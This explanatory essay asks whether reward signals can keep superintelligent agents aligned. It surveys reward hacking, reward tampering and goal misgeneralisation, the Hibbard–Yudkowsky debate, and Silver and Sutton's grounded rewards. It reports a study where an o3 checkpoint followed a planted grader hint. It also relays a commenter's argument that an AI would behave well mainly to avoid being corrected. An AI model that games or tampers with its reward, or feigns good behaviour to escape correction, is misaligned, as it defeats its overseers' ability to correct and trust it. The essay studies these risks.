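# Can a Reward Signal Keep a Superintelligent Agent's Values Aligned with Its Designers' Intent?

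## Reward, learning and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and is trained to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, and they now use it to turn models that predict text into assistants that write software and answer questions. The designers' intent is what they want the system to bring about, which differs from the score, since the score is only a number that their program or their judges produce.

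In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They set aside the questions of whose intentions should count and how to combine the intentions of many people. In this context, an agent's values are whatever steers its behaviour, including in situations that nobody has scored.

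The question is whether a score can give a superintelligent agent the right values, and whether the agent would then keep them. A superintelligent agent is a system that acts towards goals and outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if sufficiently capable agents always find a shortcut to their reward, there is a limit to how far anyone can safely push reinforcement learning, and the builders of advanced AI need another method.

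### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a single number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number, and the policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions.

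*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the risks of this arrangement with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. In a version of this example, the robot works through the night in a building of ten rooms. Its observations come from its own sensors, and its actions include driving, sweeping, mopping and emptying bins. Every hour a program processes a picture from the ceiling camera in each room, counts the rooms that look clean, and sends the robot that count as its reward. The designers want not only a high count but also a clean office when people arrive in the morning, with nothing broken and nobody's belongings in the bin.

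The robot's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The usual measure of this is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program counts 2, 4 and then 5 clean rooms in the last three hours of a shift. The return is 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 5 = 9.65. The same counts in the opposite order give 10.22, so the return is higher when more rooms are clean early. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite for an agent that runs forever, and it favours reaching goals quickly. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future weigh almost as much as present ones, so long plans become worthwhile.

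The robot cannot know its return in advance, so many methods have it learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Temporal-difference learning, one standard way to learn it, corrects each estimate using the reward that follows and the next estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for its present situation is 9. An hour later the program counts 4 clean rooms, and the robot's estimate for its new situation is 6. Together these imply that the earlier estimate should have been 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, so the learning rule moves it part of the way there. Other methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high returns. Although the reward comes from outside the robot, the value function learned from past rewards is part of the robot and continues to guide its choices in rooms where the program has never counted anything.

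In supervised learning, by contrast, people label each training example with the right answer, and the system learns to reproduce the labels. To train the robot this way, somebody would have to specify the correct movement in thousands of situations. With a reward, people only have to score results, which is much of the method's appeal. The robot finds the movements by trial, so it must divide its time between actions that it knows score well and untested ones that might score better. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so that a person can train an agent to do what that person cannot. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. The drawback of using a reward is that nobody specifies, or necessarily inspects, how the agent gets its score.

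### How developers train language models

Most of the recent evidence on this subject comes from language models, which go through reinforcement learning only after much other training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, in which developers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a massive body of text, given the tokens before it. This produces a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model reproduces the patterns in its data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same prediction task using examples of instructions paired with good responses.

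Reinforcement learning comes next, and its reward can come from human preferences or automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and developers use thousands of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, lists unit tests on code and exact matches with a known answer among the usual automatic checks, and says that preference training teaches "taste" against a learned judge, while automatic checks teach "judgment" against a program. The grader is whatever does the scoring, in training or in a later test, and may be a person, a program or another model.

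The loop is the same as the robot's. The model is the policy, its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token or, when it works as an agent, a command to software. The robot's room-counting program corresponds to an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that since January 2025 improvements in capability had come increasingly from these later stages of training, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

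### Three things that "aligned by reward" can mean

The claim that a reward signal keeps an agent aligned has three parts, and people who disagree about it often dispute different parts.

1. *Measurement*: the reward measures what the designers intend.
2. *Pursuit*: the agent pursues what the reward measures.
3. *Scale*: measurement and pursuit both still hold when the agent is far more capable than its designers.

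Each can fail by itself. When only measurement fails, the robot learns perfectly to pursue what the program registers, but the program registers the wrong thing, which is floors with nothing on them. The robot stuffs litter into cupboards and throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because the picture from the ceiling looks equally good either way. Everitt and colleagues describe this gap by separating the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

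Pursuit can fail even when the program's judgement is perfect. Suppose only the carpeted rooms in the training building ever got dirty, so the robot learned to seek out carpet and vacuum it, which earned full marks there. When its owners move it to a building with a filthy tiled kitchen, it drives past the kitchen to vacuum a spotless carpet, and the program correctly gives it a low count. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for this kind of mismatch between the reward function that people supplied and the one that the agent seems, from its behaviour, to be optimising.

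Even if measurement and pursuit have passed every trial, the reward can fail at scale, when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the count matches what an inspector would find, and the robot does aim at clean rooms. This match may depend on the robot's limits, because a robot that can only sweep and mop can raise the count only by cleaning. A far more capable robot has other ways to raise it, including some that its designers have never thought of and could not recognise in a camera picture. Amodei and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In their example, the amount of bleach a robot uses tracks how much it cleans, until the designers reward bleach use and the robot pours bleach down the drain.

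Leike and colleagues note that a better-performing agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but is also better at avoiding unsafe states. Which effect is stronger as capability grows is an empirical question, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligent agent. Tests on present models give direct evidence about measurement and pursuit, but conclusions about scale must rely on trends and argument.

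### Four kinds of failure

Four recurring terms in this debate are easy to confuse because the same incident can fall under more than one of them.

*Reward hacking* is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, the robot locks each room after cleaning it. The room stays clean and the count stays at ten, but the staff cannot get to their desks. The cameras and the program are working correctly, and the program's reports about the rooms are accurate.

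*Reward tampering* is interfering with the process that produces the reward, whether with its program, its inputs or the people who give it. The robot would be tampering if it got into the computer that runs the program and made it return ten every hour, or if it corrupted the program's input by hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of a camera. An older name for tampering is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues keep tampering separate from "gaming" a reward function, while Leike and colleagues treat the two as kinds of reward hacking, which is the more convenient convention. The distinction matters because a more accurate reward model helps against gaming, whereas tampering calls for secure software, hardware and feedback.

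*Reward-seeking* is choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. The term describes the reason for an action, whereas hacking and tampering describe the action itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports a simple example. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved late in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

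Hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model may have learned the narrow habit of marking difficult software tests as "skip", which is a hack, without ever reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly for as long as it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded. This exposes an ambiguity in the pursuit condition. One robot may want clean rooms and another may want a high count. They do the same work while the count is accurate, but behave differently when the count is wrong or nobody is counting.

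*Goal misgeneralisation* is learning a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from the intended goal in new situations. The carpet-loving robot is an example. The best-known real one, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of a level rather than to collect the coin that usually lay there. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when the agent keeps its skills in the new setting. It therefore covers a robot that navigates an unfamiliar building expertly in pursuit of the wrong goal, but not one that just spins in circles, which can do less harm. Better scoring of the training examples would not have helped the carpet-loving robot, since the scores were already right, but adding some dirty kitchens to the examples might have.

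### The reward hypothesis

Much of this work is based on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. Sutton, one of the founders of the field, claimed that any goal or purpose can sensibly be understood as an attempt to maximize the average total of a single number received step by step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward function depending only on the latest step can reproduce the ordering if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

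- Completeness: for any two options, the holder prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor and changes nothing else.

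The result covers the case that matters for alignment, in which a designer has the preferences and a separate agent learns.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the completeness axiom rules out the preferences of anyone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared, and that the independence axiom rules out some attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) likewise argues against putting all of an agent's objectives into one number. People trying to write down what is good for humanity might notice these restrictions, although the designers of a cleaning robot probably never would.

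Even if the hypothesis were true without exception, the question about superintelligent agents would remain open, as a short argument from Leike and colleagues shows. Suppose a reward function gives reward only when the agent's history is one in which it behaves as its user intends. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave as intended, so a suitable reward function exists whenever intended behaviour is possible. The proof is sound, but it gives engineers almost no help in building such an agent. Someone would still have to recognise the right histories, including ones too complex for any person to judge. A reward model would have to learn them from a practical amount of data, and training would have to produce an agent that maximises this reward rather than one that merely did well on its training examples. The hypothesis concerns only what a numerical reward can express,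 so it leaves open the problems of measurement, pursuit and scale, which concern whether people can find the right reward and how an agent responds to it. Refuting the hypothesis would not settle the question either, since a reward that ignores a few incomparable values might still produce an agent that its designers are content with.

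## The case that a reward signal can carry human values

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed making human happiness the reward of superintelligent machines. He expected such machines within about a hundred years. He doubted that democratic societies would ban them, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting, so he asked what goals they should have.

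### Learned values in place of laws

The best-known answer came from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which in 1942 set out three laws for robots: do not harm humans or, through inaction, allow them to be harmed; obey human orders; and protect yourself. Each law gives way to those before it. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement, which is why societies have judges. A law telling the cleaning robot never to discard anything valuable would leave it to decide whether a torn envelope with a phone number on it is valuable. He compared governing a machine by laws to building intelligence out of hand-written rules, an approach he thought had failed. He also worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

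His alternative came from biology. Animals learn, and learning needs some set of values to reinforce one behaviour over another. In humans these values are emotions. The designers of a learning machine have to give it some such values anyway, so they could choose the wish that people be happy and prosper, which Hibbard called love. He described three steps:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
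2. Designers fix the result of this learning as the reward of more complex machines. Human happiness then reinforces what the machine did, and unhappiness discourages it.
3. The complex machines learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and these predictions also serve as reward. Predictions of health and wealth could be added.

Developers now call the product of the first step a reward model. The third step matters because many actions please people immediately but hurt them later, and a machine that only counted smiles would favour such actions.

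Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model was the love of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. He also noticed that people usually want to be with those they love, which could be oppressive in a machine. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want its company, so that it would try to be attractive without forcing itself on anyone.

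He thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values in its own interest. People would understand its thoughts about as well as pets understand their owners', so they could never sort out the effects of a conflict between its interests and theirs. In return, they would have to take responsibility for the machine's happiness. He expected voters to support a law requiring intelligent machines to love all humans, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals. But his rule limits only what designers reward, so a machine could still come to protect itself as a means of making people happy.

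### Recognition that keeps learning

By 2004 Hibbard had changed the second step. A recogniser fixed at the start would go out of date as the world changed, especially a world that intelligent machines were changing. Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), therefore proposed an artificial brain made of several learning processes, each with its own inputs, outputs and source of reinforcement. Two sets of them matter for safety:

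- One learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reinforcement is agreement from the people whom it currently recognises.
- The other learns how to act in the world. Its reinforcement is human happiness, as judged by the first.

Suppose the machine moves an old man to a quieter flat and the recogniser scores him as content, but he and his daughter say he is lonely. Their disagreement corrects the recogniser, and the machine gets less reward for a similar expression next time. This arrangement is circular because agreement counts only if it comes from those the recogniser already classes as people. If it wrongly left somebody out, that person's protest would not correct it.

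Other processes would learn to predict what the machine senses, reinforced by accuracy, building a model of the world for planning. Only human happiness would reinforce outward behaviour. Hibbard thought a machine could still be highly intelligent under this restriction, since reinforcement by its human teachers' happiness should be enough for it to learn social skills such as language.

In the 2004 paper, Hibbard also described how the machine should add up happiness. He wanted a heavy weight on the long term, which means a discount factor γ close to 1. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 points of happiness today and takes away 1 point on every later day. Its return is 10 − γ/(1 − γ), compared with 0 for leaving the person alone. The return is +1 at γ = 0.9, so the machine supplies the drug, but −89 at γ = 0.99, so it doesn't. Hibbard added that a long horizon would lead the machine to use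 its model of the world to study what makes people happy over a lifetime.

He also wanted unhappiness to weigh much more than happiness, so that the machine would attend first to those who are worst off, as the mother does. The dead would stay in the calculation, counted as maximally unhappy. Suppose three people score 8, 6 and −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, for an average of 3.3. If the third person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 7, so the machine gains from the death. If the dead person stays in at −10, the average falls to 1.3. But this rule gives the machine no reason to let a suffering patient die, even one who asks to, because nobody alive can score lower than the dead.

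These weights are hard to reconcile with Hibbard's case against laws, because although the machine learns to recognise happiness, people write the formula that combines one person's happiness with another's, and they have to foresee its loopholes. Hibbard called the details of the formula political issues and wanted an educated and involved public, rather than engineers, to decide them.

### The scenario of 2006

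Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was then writing a book chapter that used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. Hibbard protested that he had given up fixed recognition and asked him to criticise a stronger version. As quoted by Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to a public mailing list, he proposed a test for anyone who believes that reinforcement learning can produce intelligence but must fail at friendliness. They should show how it fails when a superintelligent machine meets six conditions:

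1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as humans change, even if they become superintelligent themselves.
2. It values people after death at the maximally unhappy value.
3. It combines the happiness of many people in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease their number.
4. It weights unhappiness more strongly than happiness.
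5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each.
6. It develops models of how humans interact and how this affects the happiness of each.

Designers could write conditions 2 to 4 into a formula. The machine has to learn the other three, and the argument depends mostly on the first. Yudkowsky replied that a machine's ability to tell two things apart does not determine which of them it will class as happiness.

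Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. In an earlier message with the same title, Hibbard (2006) answered that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction. He said they use that description for people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy curious conversation, and that the machine would understand it the same way. He asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared what people said they wanted, whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard replied that people express their emotions partly through what they say and the whole way they live.

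This answers the charge of crude hedonism well and shows how broadly Hibbard understood happiness. The reward has to measure something close to what people would endorse as a good life, including their objections to what the machine is doing. Hibbard accepted that the machine might need additional motives, and he wrote that making reinforcement learning work would require solving a number of open problems.

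By 2012, Hibbard worried less about a machine that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everybody else for their benefit. He explained this concern in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. He had already warned in a 2004 paper that, without a political process, machines would take on the values of the organisations that built them: profit for companies, and political and military power for governments. In that case, the reward could match the designers' intent perfectly and still be disastrous for most people.

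Muehlhauser asked Hibbard why the technical problem worried him less. Hibbard attributed this to different intuitions and said he had no proof of a solution. He conceded that rewards sent to an agent from its environment cause problems, and explained that he had often used "reinforcement learning" loosely, for any agent that maximises a discounted sum of future utility.

### Rewards measured in the world

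Sutton took up a related idea in 2025 with David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. In *Reward is enough* (2021), written with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, they had proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal can demand many skills in a complex world. That hypothesis is about capability, and an agent could become very capable by maximising a reward that nobody would want it to pursue. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent with a single reward signal does not seem steerable towards whatever its users want, and they sketch a way to make it so.

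An expert who scores a language model's answer usually does so before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they argue that it limits how well the agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment. An agent that teaches languages could learn from exam results, and a science agent working on global warming could learn from carbon dioxide measurements. People can give grounded rewards too. Someone who says a cake was tasty after eating it is reporting a consequence of the recipe, while an expert who has only read the recipe is guessing how the cake will taste.

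A second neural network would turn such signals into a reward that suits the user. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the environment, and puts out a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. The user also says from time to time how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network accordingly. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels:

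- At the lower level, the agent looks for a policy that maximises the return Σ γᵗ r(xₜ; φ). Here xₜ is what the network observes at step t, and φ is the network's adjustable settings.
- At the upper level, training changes φ so that the resulting behaviour satisfies the user more.

Suppose the fitness reward is w times the number of steps in thousands, plus the hours of sleep, with w starting at 0.5. A day with 10,000 steps and 7.5 hours of sleep earns 12.5. A day with 20,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 16, so the agent pushes the user to take long walks late at night. The user complains of exhaustion, and training lowers w to 0.1. The two days now earn 8.5 and 8, so the agent prefers the gentler one. The user did not have to know the right weight, or how to get a reluctant person to exercise. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous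 learning in this way.

They note that one can regard the user's feedback as the agent's real objective and the network's output as an internal reward built to serve it. On this reading, the system again depends ultimately on human judgement, but people now judge results they have lived with. That should be easier than judging a plan, which fits the assumption in Leike and colleagues' proposal that outcomes are easier to judge than to produce. This reading also implies that the measured signals do not secure the designers' intent by themselves. For example, an agent can raise a student's Spanish exam results by drilling them on past papers, and the network will learn to give weight to conversation only if the student notices that they cannot hold one and complains.

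### What Silver and Sutton expect for safety

Silver and Sutton accept that this kind of learning will increase some risks. Agents that act on their own for months give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. They say further research is surely needed, but they also expect some benefits.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, and can notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress and change that behaviour. People can also correct a bad reward function by trial and error. The essay argues that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody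 games the system. They admit that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

The last benefit is that an agent that needs physical trials can progress only as fast as those trials allow. A new drug will still take time to test, however clever its designer is. This limit applies much less to mathematics or software. The essay's own example comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program.

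Sutton has doubts about the aim of alignment itself. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 talk in which Sutton questioned whether AI systems' goals should always mirror human ones and whether people need strict control over them. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but suggested that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans augmented by it, because nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. When Patel suggested giving AI good values as parents do, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He suggested that people should seek to make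 change voluntary rather than imposed, and observed that children will still develop values that seem strange to their parents.

So one of the plan's two proposers does not think a superintelligent agent must keep its designers' values permanently. The plan may still be useful to people who do think so, but it is better described as a way to steer agents than as a way to make their values permanent.

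In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind and launched a London company that intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn reports was the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

### The premises behind both proposals

Hibbard's machine serves everyone's happiness, while Silver and Sutton's agent serves whatever goal its user sets. Hibbard's political worry therefore applies more strongly to Silver and Sutton's agent, since a user may want something that harms other people. The two proposals still rely on much the same assumptions.

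Both assume that learning works better than written rules. Hibbard argued for this in the 2012 dialogue using the history of language processing. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real usage did better. He inferred that people cannot write down rules that capture their own behaviour, including their values. Language models have since shown that he was right about language. Whether the same is true of values depends on what the machine learns from, because ordinary text contains many examples of language but shows people's values only indirectly, mixed with their prejudices. Hibbard recognised this difficulty and thought designers might have to remove some wishes from what the machine learns, such as the wish of some groups to subjugate others.

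They also assume that a reward separates ends from means. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning this way. If he is right, designers can set the end once and let the agent get better at the means without threatening its values. The argument depends on the pursuit condition, because the agent has to adopt the end that the reward expresses. Hibbard was confident that it would. In 2001 he even suggested that human minds moved into machines would unlearn their selfish emotions under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement" from built-in love. He offered no experiment in support, and Silver and Sutton do not discuss in their essay whether an agent might learn some other goal that happens to earn the same reward.

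The most distinctive assumption is that recognition improves with capability. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that rewarded itself for smiles and filled the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a person. In 2012 he argued more generally that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. If the reward improves along with the agent, it becomes a safer measure as the agent grows more capable, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. Muehlhauser accepted that such a machine could learn human values but denied that it would therefore be motivated by them. Hibbard's own 2004 design could have this problem, because the part that recognises happiness and the part that plans learn separately.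 The planner could come to understand people very well while the recogniser, which sets the reward, kept making mistakes.

Finally, both proposals rely on feedback to correct the designers' initial mistakes. In Hibbard's design, people correct the machine's idea of happiness, and in Silver and Sutton's, the user corrects the mixture of signals. This is an advantage over fixed laws and fixed rewards because nobody has to get the values right on the first attempt. But it works only if people notice an error while they can still act on it and the agent doesn't interfere with their complaints. In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes that Silver and Sutton's plan can meet such requirements.

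## The objection that training examples do not settle what is valued

Hibbard would teach a machine what to value through examples of happy people's faces, and Silver and Sutton through examples of satisfied users' reports. Yudkowsky objects that any set of examples fits many rules, so a machine can learn one its teachers never had in mind. The machine's rule and the teachers' rule may give the same answers about everything that exists during training but different answers about things that only a superintelligent agent could make. He illustrated this in 2006 with the galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, which set off ten days of emails with Hibbard.

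### The tank detector

Yudkowsky paired the smiley faces with a story about the US Army, which he tells in full in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In the story, Army researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then sorted the other 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days and their forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

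The tank story may not be true. Yudkowsky had met several versions of it and never found an original source, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does explain why a good test result can mislead. The second hundred photographs had the same accidental link between tanks and clouds as the first hundred, so testing on them could not reveal the mistake. A learner's past success gives a statistical guarantee about new cases only when they come from the same distribution as the old ones. A superintelligent agent would probably break that condition through its own actions, since it could fill the world with things that were not in its training examples.

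### Telling things apart and classing them

Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that a smiley face would not fool it. Two days later he challenged Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, meaning goodwill towards people. He argued that the tank detector failed at intelligence, and that an unintelligent machine is no threat. The smiley story, he said, placed the same failure in one part of an otherwise brilliant machine.

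Yudkowsky answered that he was describing a failure of friendliness, which requires no failure of intelligence. A program can easily tell two pictures apart by checking whether their pixels differ, but classing them as good or bad examples requires a rule, which comes from whoever is doing the sorting. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high consists of 65,536 ones and zeros, with no extra digit to mark it as a good example of anything.

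He gave two sets of data to make the point. In the 2008 version, the machine first learns from three smiles, which its teachers label "yes", and from some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they label "no". Later, as a superintelligence, it meets new things, including galaxies, molecular smiley faces and nanofactories (factories that build things molecule by molecule). At least two rules fit everything it learned:

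| What the machine meets | Teachers' label | Rule 1: smiling human faces | Rule 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No | No |
| A new human smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

A machine that has learned Rule 2 can distinguish a smiling woman from a molecular drawing as well as anyone, but it counts both. Yudkowsky argued that to get Rule 1 instead, designers must put something into the machine that the new data do not contain. The training examples are meant to supply this, but they do so only if the machine sorts them by the same method as the people who labelled them.

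He also reversed the tank story. If the designers had wanted a weather detector, and the same photographs and labels had produced a network that spotted tanks, they would have called that stupid too. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky had said that people measure stupidity by distance from their own aims, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same "mistake" with the same photographs. This is a good answer to the dilemma as Hibbard stated it, since more intelligence would not have changed the result.

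Hibbard's better reply accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and argued that it would learn to. People constantly rely on shared classifications to understand one another, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. If the machine's classifier is rewarded for agreeing with people, a sufficiently intelligent machine will agree with them wherever they agree among themselves. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, but he thought his newer design made it more likely. He said he would step in if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

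Yudkowsky had already objected that the machine must learn to recognise agreement too. It might class tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people who agree with it. Correction might also come too late, because nobody teaches the machine that such objects don't count while it is too weak to make them, and once it can make them, they outnumber the protests. At five thousand atoms each, a gram of carbon would yield about ten billion billion molecular smiley faces, against some eight billion frowning people. Averaging happiness, as Hibbard recommended, would not help if the recogniser classed each smiley as a person.

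But the loudspeakers are a problem only if the machine has already learned a strange idea of agreement. If its idea is close to the human one, the loudspeakers do not count as agreement, and people's corrections work as Hibbard intended. The dispute therefore depends on how likely a learner is to settle on a strange rule when an ordinary one also fits the training examples.

### What the count of possible concepts proves

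Yudkowsky supported his side by counting the possible concepts. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white pictures of the size he described, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is any way of sorting all of them into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. A learner with no preference among these concepts would need a label for every possible picture before it could single out the right concept.

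A smaller case shows why. A two-by-two picture has 4 pixels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. If a teacher labels 8 of the pictures, 2⁸ = 256 concepts still fit every label. For any unlabelled picture, 128 of these give "yes" and 128 give "no". The split is still even after 15 labels, when two concepts are left and one gives "yes" for the last picture while the other gives "no". A learner that treated all concepts alike would therefore never learn anything about an unlabelled picture.

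Yudkowsky concluded that learning from examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, the learner's tendency to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. That is correct, but counting the rules that fit does not show which ones a real learner favours. The count applies to cats and chairs as much as to happiness, and also to children, who learn what a smile is from a tiny fraction of the possible examples. If the count alone showed that a machine would learn the wrong concept of happiness, it would also show that no machine could learn to recognise a cat, which machines do well. The count shows only that a learner needs a bias. Whether the bias is the wrong one depends on how the learner works and what data it gets.

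Yudkowsky expected trouble with happiness in particular because, he argued, the borders of some concepts depend on people's values, often without their noticing. Molecular smileys seem obviously not to be smiles because nobody wants a machine to make them. Yet somebody sorting works of art would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that old examples do not cover. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. No collection of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support.

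He called words such as "good" and "happy" magical categories when designers expect them to convey all of this without further work. The argument is strong against a machine that learns only from labelled pictures, but weaker against one that also learns from people's arguments about hard cases, since these include some of the considerations that change where people draw the borders. Part of the Schiavo problem is that people themselves disagreed about her, so there was no settled human classification for a machine to get right or wrong.

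### Forced smiles

Yudkowsky's second point does not depend on any mistake in classification. If a detector classified every facial expression a human could make as Hibbard would, a weak machine rewarded by it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. A superintelligent machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then manufacture more faces. The detector would correctly classify these as human smiles, but smiling would no longer indicate happiness, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

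A commenter on the essay added that the machine would hardly need its programmers' smiles even early on. If it wanted smiles and understood its prospects, the few it got by pleasing the programmers would matter little compared with those it could produce later, so it would behave well mainly to keep them from correcting it.

This point refutes a reward based on expressions alone. It is weaker against Hibbard's later position, because he had by then defined happiness as long-term life satisfaction, which a person whose face is wired to smile lacks. But life satisfaction is harder to recognise, since most people can judge a smile at a glance but may argue for years about whether someone's life is going well.

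### How language models changed the argument

For some years nobody could test what bias a capable learner would have about human values. Language models made a test possible, and they did better on ordinary cases than the smiley story would suggest. They learn from an enormous record of people praising and blaming one another and explaining themselves, and they can usually identify which of two outcomes people would prefer and why.

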